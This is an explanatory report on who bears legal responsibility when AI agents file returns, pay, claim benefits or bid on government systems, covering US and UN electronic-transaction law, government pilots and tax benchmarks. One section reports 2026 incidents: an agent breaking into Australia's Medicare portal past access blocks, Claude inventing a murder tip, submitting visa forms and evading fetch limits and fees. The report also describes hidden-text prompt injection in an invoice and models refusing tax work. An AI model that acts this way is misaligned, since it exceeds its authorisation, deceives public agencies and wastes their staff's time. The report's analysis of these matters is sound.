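# Who is legally responsible when AI agents deal with government systems

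## What does it mean for an AI agent to deal with a government system?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose steps towards a goal and then carries them out, such as opening a web page, filling in a form and pressing "submit". Governments take in tax returns, payments, benefit claims and bids for contracts through websites and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. An agent can in principle use any of these for a person or a firm. When it does, the law has to establish who is responsible for a form that perhaps no human has read.

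### Filing, paying, claiming and contracting

Most of what an agent might do on a public system is filing, paying, claiming or contracting. Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026) reported that Mark Sawade, chief information officer of the Australian Taxation Office, expects people to say to a personal agent, "it's now mid-July, can you please just fill out my income tax return?" A delivery firm's agent might pay the road charge each time a van enters the city centre. Someone who has lost a job might have an agent claim unemployment benefit. A cleaning company's agent might find a tender on a procurement portal and offer to clean twelve schools at a fixed price. If the council accepts, the company has to clean them at that price.

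The damage a mistake does depends on the act. Returns and claims state facts, usually with a declaration that they are true, so a mistake in one is a false statement to the government. A payment states almost nothing, but when one is made by mistake, the money is gone. A bid is a promise, so a mistake in one can commit the bidder to something it didn't intend. The acts can also overlap, since a tax return that ends in a refund is also a claim for money.

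### One request, from the instruction to the receipt

Suppose a self-employed electrician lives in a country whose tax authority accepts returns from outside software. She subscribes to an AI assistant that can read her email and bank statements, and she types, "Do my tax return and claim whatever I can."

One company, the deployer, sells the electrician the assistant. Often another company, the developer, trained the model inside it. The deployer's software adds standing instructions to her request (keep to the tax rules, ask before spending money) and sends both to the model. The model replies with text, first a rough plan (find the invoices, add up the income, look up the deductions, fill in the return, submit it) and then a request to run a tool, such as a search of her inbox. The deployer's software runs the search and passes the result back to the model, which uses it to choose the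 next step. This loop may repeat dozens of times. Nobody wrote the sequence of steps in advance, and the electrician sees only as much of it as the deployer chooses to show her.

The agent eventually needs access to her tax account. She may log in herself and let the agent work in the same browser session, in which case the authority's records show only her. Or the authority may issue a token, a string of characters that lets a particular program do certain things in her account without her password. OAuth, a widely used standard, works this way. A token could also record what she allowed, which is the idea behind delegation credentials. The account holder may not be the user. A bookkeeper's login may cover forty clients, and many people do their parents' paperwork under their parents' names.

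The agent then files the return. If there is an API, the agent sends a structured message with a taxpayer number, an income figure, the deductions, and a field set to "true" to declare that everything is correct. If there is no API, the agent has to use the website that the authority built for people, either by reading the code behind the page or by looking at screenshots and clicking on what it finds there.

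Some products stop before this point and ask the user to confirm. Companies that sell shopping agents use confirmation prompts and limits on purchase size to avoid disputes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, and many of those agents still do not run fully on their own. A prompt brings the user back into the decision, but the user may not understand what they are confirming. The electrician, for example, may tap "yes" on a nine-page return without reading it.

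The authority's computer then checks whether the taxpayer number exists, the fields are complete, the sums add up and the income matches what her bank reported. None of these checks establishes what she wanted. Parazzoli and Monge, two writers on digital government, point out in *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents* (2026) that when a citizen brings the agent, the government cannot choose the model, see the prompt or audit the reasoning, and it cannot tell whether the citizen intended what the agent submitted.

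If the checks find nothing wrong, the system sends back a receipt. The return may then count as lodged, so that tax falls due or a refund is sent to her bank, and a time limit for corrections may start to run. The country's law, not the software, determines which of these things happens and when.

That makes five parties, not counting the AI agent itself: the user, the deployer, the developer, the account holder and the agency. Stern and Greenwood begin *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a guide to the US law on shopping agents, by rejecting the idea that a company can shift liability onto the agent. The agent is software, so it can't owe anything or make its own agreements.

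In law, an agent is someone who acts for another, the principal, and can bind that principal to third parties. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, but the company that runs it might be. Stern and Greenwood think a customer could argue in a US court that the company was acting as her legal agent and owed her the strict duties of loyalty that come with the role. Whether the argument succeeds would depend on the terms she accepted and how she set up the software, among other things.

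Some deployers will also have their own reasons to file claims. Claims-management companies have long filed compensation claims in bulk for a share of the proceeds. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, expect these companies to adopt AI agents, and note that companies already advertise AI for this purpose. A firm that earns a share of every successful claim will design its agent differently from how the electrician would.

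### Whose act, with what effect, at whose cost

Asking who is responsible when something goes wrong raises three separate questions. Attribution concerns whose act it was. Legal effect concerns whether, for example, a tax return is valid, a bid is binding or a payment has cleared a debt. Liability concerns who must pay, repay or be punished.

The law can treat an agent's act as its user's own without settling whether the act is binding or who bears the loss. Suppose the agent deducted the price of a van that the electrician never bought. The law might treat the return as hers, and as valid until someone corrects it, but she might or might not owe a penalty on top of the missing tax, and the deployer might or might not have to compensate her for her loss. Or suppose the cleaning company's agent left a zero off its price. The bid could be the company's own act but not bind it, if the council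 must have seen that the figure was a mistake. US law on ordinary purchases already separates the question of whose act it was from the question of whether it is binding. Under a model statute that 49 states have adopted, an "electronic agent", meaning a program that acts without a person reviewing each action, can probably commit its user to a purchase. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the same statute lets individuals out of some mistaken transactions if they had no chance to prevent or correct the error.

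Officials also conflate these questions. At a conference in September 2026, Jonathon Thorpe, deputy chief executive of Services Australia, which pays the country's benefits, raised the case of a citizen who sets up an agent without proper guardrails. Thorpe asked, "What's government's responsibility in that interaction?" The question is fair but has no single answer, because an agency might be entitled to treat a claim as the citizen's own and still be unable to punish the citizen for its contents.

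### Four ways it goes wrong

The electrician's agent might misread facts, for instance by taking an invoice for 4,100 as 41,000 or counting a transfer from her savings as income. It might also get every figure right but misapply a rule, such as by deducting the whole cost of a van she uses half the time for her family, in a country that allows only the business share.

It might do something outside its instructions. She asked for a draft and it submitted the return, or it spotted an error in last year's return and amended that one too. (What OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 about its agents and US government websites was a good deal more serious than this.)

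Or someone else might be directing the agent. One of the invoices in the electrician's inbox contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI that reads it to replace the bank details for the refund. The model receives the invoice and her request as one stream of text and may act on either. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

These failures can look exactly alike to the agency, which receives a return with a wrong number and nothing on the form to show whether the agent misread an invoice, misjudged a deduction, went beyond its instructions or followed text planted by a fraudster. The cause still matters a great deal in law. Human bookkeepers also misread invoices and misjudge deductions, so existing rules have something to compare those errors with. An agent that goes beyond its instructions raises the issue of authority, meaning the power to bind someone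 else. Planted text adds a wrongdoer from outside the chain, who may never be found.

The categories are hard to tell apart when instructions are vague, as they usually are. The electrician said "claim whatever I can", so if the agent takes an aggressive view of the van, it is unclear whether it has misapplied the rule or done what she asked. A court would want to see exactly what she typed and the steps the agent took. If those records were kept, the deployer probably has them.

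### How far governments had opened their services by late 2026

Parazzoli and Monge distinguish between agents that a government deploys itself and agents that citizens deploy "onto" the government. In the first case, the state is both the deployer and the agency. It picks the model, sets the permissions and keeps the logs, so it will find it hard to blame someone else for a mistake. In the second case, it receives only the submission. By late 2026, governments had made real progress with their own agents but very little with agents deployed by others.

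Ukraine had gone furthest. Diia.AI, the assistant on the state's Diia portal, began issuing income certificates in September 2025. Citizens log in to the portal before typing a request, according to UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine*, so the citizen's identity is established before the agent acts. By March 2026, more than 200,000 people had used it and obtained over 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. That is about three certificates per hundred users, which suggests that most people used it to ask questions.

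On 14 May 2026 the Diia.AI assistant became available in the Diia mobile app and began handling residency certificates and traffic fines, according to *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. The ministry said users could pay fines directly in the chat. Korabelov.info's *The state is switching to AI mode* reports that the assistant sends a notice of the fine with a payment link. So the driver still seems to decide whether to pay, and the hardest questions about mistaken payments do not yet arise.

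Britain was still planning and piloting such agents. Workplace Journal's *AI agents set to coach young people into careers under government trials* (2025) reported that in August 2025 the government invited AI companies to help test agents that could fill in forms, book appointments and complete applications. The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* gave the example of an agent that would help someone moving house by updating their driving licence, registering them with a new doctor and putting them on the right electoral roll. It mentioned a possible national rollout from late 2027.

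In January 2026 the UK government partnered with Anthropic, an American AI company, to build an optional assistant, initially for jobseekers. It expected a pilot later that year. Anthropic calls the assistant an agentic system that guides people through government processes. The government's older tool, GOV.UK Chat, only answers questions and is designed to stay within the scope of official guidance, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026).

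The United States also launched a government-run chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. The White House wants it to be the first stop for federal services, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services* (2026). At the launch, the president signed an executive order that requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site, according to Robles's *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (2026).

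The best measurements of agents used by citizens come from the World Bank. In *RADAR*, Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026) had agents try to obtain a birth certificate through government portals in 166 countries, stopping when a site required a login or another personal credential. They also asked chatbots about twenty public services in each country. The chatbots' answers scored higher than the agents' progress in every country, by an average of 2.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two scores used different marking schemes, so the direction of the gap is more informative than its size.

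On interfaces built for machines, 84 per cent of the observations scored zero, meaning that most governments offered agents only the website they had made for people. These measurements have limitations. The agents graded their own attempts, though a second model audited the logs, and every run came from one American cloud region, whose traffic some portals may flag as suspicious. The runs also date from the first half of 2026. Newer models would probably get further through a badly built site, but they would still face the login requirement.

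The tests stopped there, so they don't show whether an agent could have filed or paid anything. Jordan and colleagues limit their advice to public information, such as fees and eligibility rules, and say that friction around payment and identity checks "is often doing exactly the job it should". The official interfaces for agents that they found also provide information. The US Government Publishing Office opened a preview of one in January 2026 that gives agents access to federal documents, and India has one for official statistics, but neither accepts filings or payments.

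The Australian officials Sawade and Thorpe both expect citizens' agents to deal with the government eventually, but said in September 2026 that their agencies were a long way from it. The first obstacle was proving who someone is. Thorpe said that Australia lacks "the plumbing necessary for agentic identity", and also named liability as a key challenge.

None of this stops people from using agents, but there is little evidence that they do. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in demand for government services across 11 jurisdictions, including lawsuits in Germany's social courts, objections to property valuations in the Netherlands and disability claims in Brazil. Officials or another reputable source had attributed each surge to AI. In nearly every case, a chatbot had written the text and a person had done the rest by hand. As of August 2026, agents that navigate government websites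 on their own were "not yet evident".

The same researchers acknowledge that this finding is weaker than it sounds. Officials notice AI when a letter runs to thousands of pages or reads like an AI imitating a lawyer. An agent that types numbers into the short boxes of an online form leaves no such signs, and if it uses its owner's login, the agency's records will look as if the owner had filled in the form.

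## What have AI agents done on government systems without being asked?

A developer that runs its own agents keeps transcripts and can look up what they did, while a government agency sees only the form it receives. The best-documented cases from 2026 come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both developers reviewed their transcripts and found that agents on research or test runs had used public systems in ways nobody had asked for.

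### The Medicare statistics portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, publishes Medicare figures on a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), this was an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The article reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

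The agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from a different public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June, it broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the incident to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in California. According to the database's summary, the agent got past repeated access blocks, so the non-public data does not appear to have been left openly accessible.

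OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. The agent read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, other personal information or login credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Australian officials also knew of no access to personal Medicare information. These findings are reassuring, although OpenAI's are based on a review of its own agent.

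The break-in lasted an hour at most, but news of it didn't come out for three months. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Four weeks later, at 2.42am on 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff check that inbox once a day and found the email the next afternoon. After the weekend, on Monday 14 September, the agency's security team began checking whether the weakness was real, and on Tuesday it confirmed that it was. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the case nine days after OpenAI's email.

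The government made the break-in public on 24 September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. That was 97 days after the break-in. OpenAI's email had come on day 83, so most of the delay was OpenAI's, though the agency was not quick either. The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Information Age describes the incident as the first of its kind in Australia. It led to a taskforce and a rapid review, and gave the government another reason to pursue the AI safety law it plans for 2027.

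### The false murder tip

In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its Claude Haiku 4.5 model had to come up with example tasks on randomly selected webpages and then perform them. On 18 July, one of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a website that collects tips for the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in the tip form for one of the murders listed there (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

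Claude invented a sighting, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." It left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

How far the model departed from its instructions is less clear than the headlines suggest. According to Fortune, the model had to choose a task on each page and carry it out, and the obvious task on a tip form is to send a tip. The instruction apparently also left open what to type. It is unclear whether the instruction forbade sending forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the report of 9 October that disclosed cases of this kind, has a category for Claude "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have".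 That wording could describe a model that broke an explicit rule or one that had no such rule but should have known better. Neither Fortune nor The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) mentions a ban on sending forms in this test. If there was none, much of the fault lies with whoever set the test to run on live websites, although nobody had asked the model to claim that it remembered a suspect.

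No one has found any damage from the tip. The website's records show that it was marked as spam, and it never reached the police centre that vets tips. Anthropic found the incident on 28 September, shut down the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and the two met the next day. The police found no sign of a breach of their own systems, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They also objected that an AI system had presented a fabricated tip as coming from someone who knew something about a killing.

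Their spam filtering caught this message, which was anonymous and very vague. A tip with a plausible name, a telephone number and a few details from the case page might have got past it and taken up a detective's day.

### Visa forms and other US government sites

In its report, Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but some of the names came out anyway. According to a State Department official quoted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), an Anthropic model submitted applications for non-immigrant visas, one in May and 19 in August, through the form on the department's public website. The department processed none of them, and the official said that nobody had hacked its systems.

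This is probably the unnamed case in Fortune, in which a model submitted forms to a government website "instead of stopping before submission". Cross (2026) adds, in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, that the applications were incomplete and that the model sent them after its practice environments failed to load. Cross writes for a small trade site, so this detail needs better support, but it fits Anthropic's own explanation. The company attributes most of the behaviour it reported to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. If that explanation applies here, a model that was supposed to practise on a copy of the visa form, and found no copy, would have looked for the real one.

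If the model was told to stop before submitting, the visa case is a clearer breach of instructions than the Philadelphia case. It is also closer to what might happen to the electrician who asks for a draft tax return and finds that the agent has filed it.

Besides sensitive forms, Anthropic lists three other kinds of behaviour:

- Claude used a basic flaw in some software to run commands on a server.
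- Claude got around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it uses to fetch webpages.

Some of the cases in the report involved US federal, state and local government websites, but Anthropic withheld the names, so outsiders can't match most of the sites to a kind of behaviour. The kind of behaviour still matters for responsibility. Running commands on someone's server resembles what OpenAI's agent did in Australia. Getting around a fee leaves an unpaid sum, so that loss is the easiest of these to calculate. The fetch tool's limits restricted Claude's own equipment, so evading them broke a rule set for the model but not necessarily one set by the website.

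Descriptions of these cases as a group varied. Engadget's headline was "Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites" (Moon, 2026). Anthropic described "minimal real-world impact" and judged the cases much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed over the summer. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force then less than a week old, referred to "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". In law, fraud usually depends on someone's state of mind, so whether the word fits is a question for the law on false claims and unauthorised entry.

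The task force also announced that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm, and called this "not optional". Curi and colleagues noted that the task force did not explain in its statement how the government would enforce this or what penalty a company would face. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company intends to keep it off until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches behaviour like this.

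### What the cases have in common

In each of these cases, a single company, either OpenAI or Anthropic, trained the model, ran the agent and set the task. There was no outside user or separate deployer with its own terms of service, so that company was the only candidate for the responsible party.

That candidate was easy to identify only because it came forward. The murder tip was unsigned. Services Australia learned of the break-in from OpenAI's email, and the State Department learned of the visa applications when Anthropic reported them on 8 October, five months after the first one. The published accounts don't describe any agency tracing this activity to an AI developer on its own.

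The harm was mostly lost staff time. Services Australia's analysts worked through at least one night to investigate and secure the portal, and the Philadelphia police had to search their tip records and meet the company. Nobody lost a benefit or paid a penalty as a result, as far as the accounts show, and no court has had to put a monetary value on the harm.

Late discovery may be the most worrying feature. Philadelphia's police heard about the tip 81 days after the model sent it, and Services Australia waited almost exactly as long for OpenAI's email. Both companies had the relevant transcripts all along but had difficulty finding them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard that can be. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations'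 real systems. The scan missed a batch of transcripts, which in August turned out to contain a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million that a preliminary scan had picked out.

That search found nothing else as serious. Anthropic published the result on 9 September, and the Philadelphia tip came to light nearly three weeks later. The search was for worse things than a false tip, so this isn't necessarily a failure, but it suggests that even a very large review can miss minor misuse of a public form. The electrician from the previous section has no review team and may never see a transcript. If her agent sends something odd to the tax authority, she will probably find out when the authority writes to her.

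These cases show that capable agents sometimes go past a limit on a real public system when nobody has asked them to and no attacker is directing them, but they don't show how often this happens. Dividing Anthropic's four serious incidents by 481 million transcripts would give a tiny but meaningless rate, since most of those transcripts showed no sign that the model could reach the internet. The cases may overstate the danger from agents that ordinary citizens use, because the OpenAI agent lacked the safeguards of a public product and few citizens would ask an assistant to invent tasks on random webpages. However, the public knows about these cases because two large companies searched their records and published what they found. Many smaller deployers could do neither, so similar incidents may have gone unreported.

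OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal without an account, and the tip form and the visa form were open to anybody. No agent in the 2026 incidents acted inside a real citizen's account, with that citizen's permission, and sent the government something false under the citizen's name. A case of that kind would matter more for the law, because the hard question about attribution is whose act the false submission would be.

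### How often agents get authorised work wrong

Errors on work the user did ask for are less dramatic but probably far more common. The best measurements of these errors come from tax calculation. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave AI models the facts of a taxpayer's year and asked them to compute the US return. A return counted as correct only if every line the test checked was right. The best model at the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about a third of the returns right.

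Models regularly made mistakes on the Child Tax Credit and the Earned Income Tax Credit, which have complicated eligibility rules. They also tended to calculate the tax from percentage brackets instead of the large lookup table used in the official method, so their results were a few dollars off. The same model could give different answers for the same return. Some models occasionally refused to prepare what they took to be a real return, so the researchers told the models they were helping to test tax software.

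In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models on the same benchmark, 51 tax returns written by certified accountants, with the forms for tax year 2025. They compared a model working alone, a model that could search the web, and a model that first wrote a program to do the calculation. In the version of the third method shown here, the model turned the tax forms and their instructions into a program, ran it on practice returns with known answers, and revised it when its results didn't match those answers. The model couldn't see the accountants' returns until the program was finished.

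| Model | Alone | With web search | Writing and revising a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 38% | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 40% | 48% | 92.5% |

*Share of returns with every line correct, tax year 2025, from Han and colleagues.*

The columns are not perfectly comparable because the methods may not have been tested on the same returns. Scores such as 38 and 66 per cent fit a set of 50 returns, while 92.5 per cent fits a set of 40. The gap between the methods is still far too large for a few missing returns to explain.

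A model working alone did hardly better in 2026 than the best model of 2025. Tax rules change every year, and a model may not have seen the latest ones in training, which would explain why web search helped GPT-6 so much. Even with search, GPT-6 got a third of the returns wrong. It got almost 89 per cent of individual lines right, but lines feed into later ones, in chains of up to 30 steps. Many of the errors were small, and GPT-6 with search got 78 per cent of returns right on a more lenient measure, which in the original benchmark forgives differences of a few dollars. The other 22 per cent had errors that a tax authority might care about.

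So an agent's error rate depends heavily on how the deployer built it, and also on the choice of model. The electrician might type the same request into two assistants that run on the same model, one of which does the sums itself while the other uses a tested program. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, got 6 per cent of returns right when it worked alone and 95 per cent when it could write and revise a program.

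A program with a perfect score can still contain errors, because the test returns exercised only about 73 per cent of the branches in the rules, the points where the calculation depends on a condition such as marital status. Han and colleagues also took 50 lines from a program that Claude Opus 5.5 had written and tried to prove that each one matched a reference program for every possible input. They succeeded for 43. In six of the other seven, the AI's version was wrong. In the last, the reference program was wrong, because it gave some widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 where the official instructions specify $200,000.

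A single error in a program can also spoil many tax returns, whereas a bookkeeper's slip spoils one client's return. When the older model GPT-5.5 wrote a program for tax year 2024, it got the line that computes the refund wrong, which spoiled every return with a refund due. A deployer that ships a faulty program may spoil thousands of returns in the same way, which would make the fault easier to prove and the total bill much larger.

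These tests cover only the arithmetic in the electrician's taxes. The benchmark supplies the facts ready for use, so no model had to read an invoice, ask whether she also drives the van at weekends, log in to her account or decide whether to press "submit". The scores also don't show whether agents do worse than the people they would replace, because accountants wrote the answers and the benchmark treats them as correct by definition. An ordinary taxpayer might well do worse than GPT-6.

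There is little evidence on the rest of the job. The World Bank's tests ended at the login page, so they didn't measure the error rate for filing. The problem is worse for benefits, because eligibility often depends on facts that no document records, such as whether two people live together as a couple. Britain's planned pilot with jobseekers might produce useful figures. The tax scores are only a rough guide to one kind of mistake until someone follows real applicants from the first question to the agency's decision and checks the claims afterwards.

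## Whose act is it when software acts alone?

Lawmakers took up this question in the 1990s, when manufacturers' computers were already ordering parts from suppliers' computers without human supervision. They decided to treat software as a tool, so that whatever it does is the act of the person using it. This rule works well for a program that reorders brake pads when stock runs low, but less well for an agent that chooses its own steps and runs on another company's servers. The statutes that adopt the rule are also mostly about contracts rather than filings such as tax returns.

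### Software as a tool in US state law

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model statutes for the US states to enact, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) in 1999. The US rules on purchases in the first section are based on it. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. UETA mainly stops people from rejecting a record or signature merely because it is electronic, and it leaves most existing contract law unchanged.

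UETA defines an "electronic agent" as software, or another automatic tool, that acts or replies to electronic messages by itself, with no individual checking or taking part in what it does. The definition doesn't require AI, so an online shop's checkout qualifies. The electrician's assistant also qualifies if it files her return on its own. If it stops for her approval and she taps "yes", an individual has acted, so the assistant probably isn't an electronic agent for that submission. But her approval makes the return harder for her to disown.

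The commissioners considered AI in the official comments that accompany the statute. They assumed that an electronic agent could do only what its programming allowed, but added that software might one day learn from experience and devise its own instructions, and that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. The comments are not law, but they make it hard to argue that an AI agent is too sophisticated to count as an electronic agent.

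Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature counts as someone's own "if it was the act of the person". The commissioners made this somewhat circular on purpose, because they wanted existing law to decide whose act something was. According to their comments, a purchase order is yours if you type your name on it, if an employee with authority types your name, or if your computer sends it automatically when stock runs low. They wanted to prevent anyone from attributing the order to a machine "as opposed to the person operating or programing the machine".

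In 1999 the operator and the programmer usually worked for the same business. The electrician operates the assistant in the sense that she typed a request, but other businesses, the deployer and the developer, programmed it. The comment rules out attributing the act to the machine but doesn't specify which of these parties it belongs to. The commissioners were firmer in their introduction to the statute, where they wrote that the actions of electronic agents "will bind the user of the machine" whether or not a human reviewed the transaction. This suggests that the electrician is bound. However, the same sentence describes machines that people have "programmed and used", and she used the assistant but didn't program it.

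A court would probably still treat the filing as her act, at least in a dispute with the tax authority. The return is in her name, she requested it, and any refund goes to her.

Section 9 also allows any kind of proof that a record was someone's act, including evidence that a security procedure such as a PIN worked properly. A login to the electrician's tax account is therefore good evidence against her, but it isn't conclusive. UETA creates no presumption from a security procedure, and she can still try to prove fraud or forgery. The commissioners mention a business that blames a hacker for an order, an excuse that a sound security procedure might defeat. The invoice with white text is a harder case because the login and the agent were both genuine, and only the instruction came from a stranger.

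Section 14 applies the same approach to contracts. Two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and so can an electronic agent and a human. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000) has almost the same wording. The commissioners explained that the intention a contract needs comes from programming and using the machine. So the cleaning company can't get out of its bid for the twelve schools by showing that nobody in the office read it. It may have other defenses, because section 14 removes only that one.

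### "Legally attributable" in US federal law

Congress passed its own statute, the *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (E-SIGN), in June 2000. Its definition of an electronic agent is nearly the same as UETA's, but the test is whether an individual reviewed or acted "at the time of the action or response". So an instruction the electrician gave an hour earlier wouldn't stop her assistant from being an electronic agent.

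Section 7001(h) bars denying legal effect to a contract or other record solely because an electronic agent helped to form, create or deliver it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

That condition contains almost everything that people are likely to fight about, and E-SIGN doesn't define it. Suppose the cleaning company tells its agent to bid for the schools, and the agent also bids for the town hall. A court would first have to decide whether the second bid is attributable to the company. It would have to look for the answer in other law, probably the state's law of agency and contract, or section 9 of UETA, which itself relies on other law. If the bid is attributable, E-SIGN prevents the company from objecting that no human was involved. If it isn't, E-SIGN gives the town nothing. Either way, the statute becomes useful only after the court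 has answered the hard question. (How far an agent's instructions limit its user's responsibility is the subject of the next section.)

The word "solely" also leaves a party free to object on other grounds, such as that the contract was a mistake or that the other side cheated.

The two American statutes overlap, but E-SIGN lets a state displace its general rules on matters of state law by adopting UETA in its official form. E-SIGN therefore matters most where federal law governs the transaction, and in New York, which has its own statute instead of UETA.

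### The international texts

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts treaties and model statutes on trade. The most widely used of its texts on electronic dealings is the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which over 90 states had enacted by 2024. Article 13 treats a message as yours if someone with your authority sent it. It also lets the recipient rely on some messages that turn out to be unauthorised.

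The UN Electronic Communications Convention of 2005 has a narrower rule on automated systems. Under article 12, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed what an automated system did, whether the system dealt with a person or another system. Like section 14 of UETA, this rule removes an objection to the contract but does not settle whose act the contract was. The Convention covers only international contracts, and few large economies have joined it. According to UNCITRAL's status table (2026), Singapore and Russia were parties on 1 September 2026. China had signed but not ratified, and Germany, France and Japan had done neither.

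In July 2024 UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which was written with AI in mind. Kern (2026), who studies whether AI can make binding declarations for a business, considers that the earlier UN instruments do not address autonomous actions by AI. The Model Law applies to any computer system "capable of carrying out actions" without a person having to review them, so adding a confirmation prompt doesn't exempt a system. It expressly includes systems that may produce different outputs from the same input, as AI models do. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide to the law that it avoided the word "autonomous" because the word might suggest that a system has a will of its own.

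Article 7 answers the question of whose act it is in a fixed order:

1. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure decides. A procurement portal's terms could provide, for instance, that any bid sent with a company's credentials is the company's bid.
2. If they haven't, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".
3. Nobody can escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.
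4. Other law decides what follows from attribution, including who is liable.

The second rule matters most for agents that citizens and small firms bring, because there will often be no agreed procedure. UNCITRAL intends it to identify the person with the strongest link to the action. A court would look at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what kind of contract it was and what the parties usually did. The user need not know about each step. Unlike UETA's drafters, UNCITRAL assumed that many people would use systems built and run by someone else. Running the system doesn't by itself make the provider responsible for the user's contract, and the user keeps any claim she has against the provider.

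This works well for the cleaning company's bid for the schools. The company wanted the contract, chose the agent and stands to gain, so the bid is its own even if a software firm runs the agent. The bid for the town hall is less clear. The company was certainly using the agent to bid for cleaning work, but it could argue that it wasn't using it "for that purpose" if "purpose" means the particular job. The third rule doesn't fully answer that argument, because the company would be objecting that it never asked for the action at all.

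The Model Law also deliberately omits a rule on state of mind. UNCITRAL's working group considered one after an event with the European Law Institute in January 2023, because contract law sometimes depends on what a party knew or intended. One suggestion was to infer the user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which it was used. The drafters dropped the idea and left the matter to judges. That was probably sensible for contracts, where a court can often rely on what a reasonable person would have understood. But it leaves the Model Law with no rule on knowledge that could be applied to false statements to government.

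Under article 10, a party that breaks a legal rule can't avoid the consequences solely because it used an automated system, unless another law provides otherwise.

A model law has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. The clearest sign of take-up so far is another template, the Commonwealth's Model Law on Digital Trade, which a member state's parliament would also have to pass. It is meant to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. CILJ, a law journal, dates the template to 2025 and confirms that it covers automated contracting.

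### The passenger called "not yet known"

Courts can reach much the same position without a special statute. Germany's Federal Court of Justice did so on 16 October 2012, in case X ZR 37/12. A man booking flights for two on an airline's website didn't yet know who would travel with him, so he typed "noch unbekannt" ("not yet known") as the second passenger's name. The airline's system accepted the entry and confirmed the booking.

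The court held that the meaning of his entry depended on how a human recipient could have understood it in good faith, not on how the system was likely to interpret and process it. The person or company using a computer to communicate, not the computer, makes or receives the declaration. A human at the airline would have seen that "not yet known" was not a name, and the website had warned that names could not be changed after booking. The airline therefore had no contract to carry a second passenger, even though the software had confirmed one.

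The decision predates modern AI agents and concerns software that received a message. Its reasoning applies just as well to software that sends one when the question is whose declaration it was or what the words meant. It is less useful when the words are clear but wrong. For example, if an agent enters an income of 41,000 instead of 4,100, a human official would also read it as 41,000.

### An individual facing a machine, and a machine facing a machine

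All of these texts attribute most mistakes to the user, so it matters whether they also let the user avoid the consequences. Section 10 of UETA does, but mainly for mistakes people make themselves.

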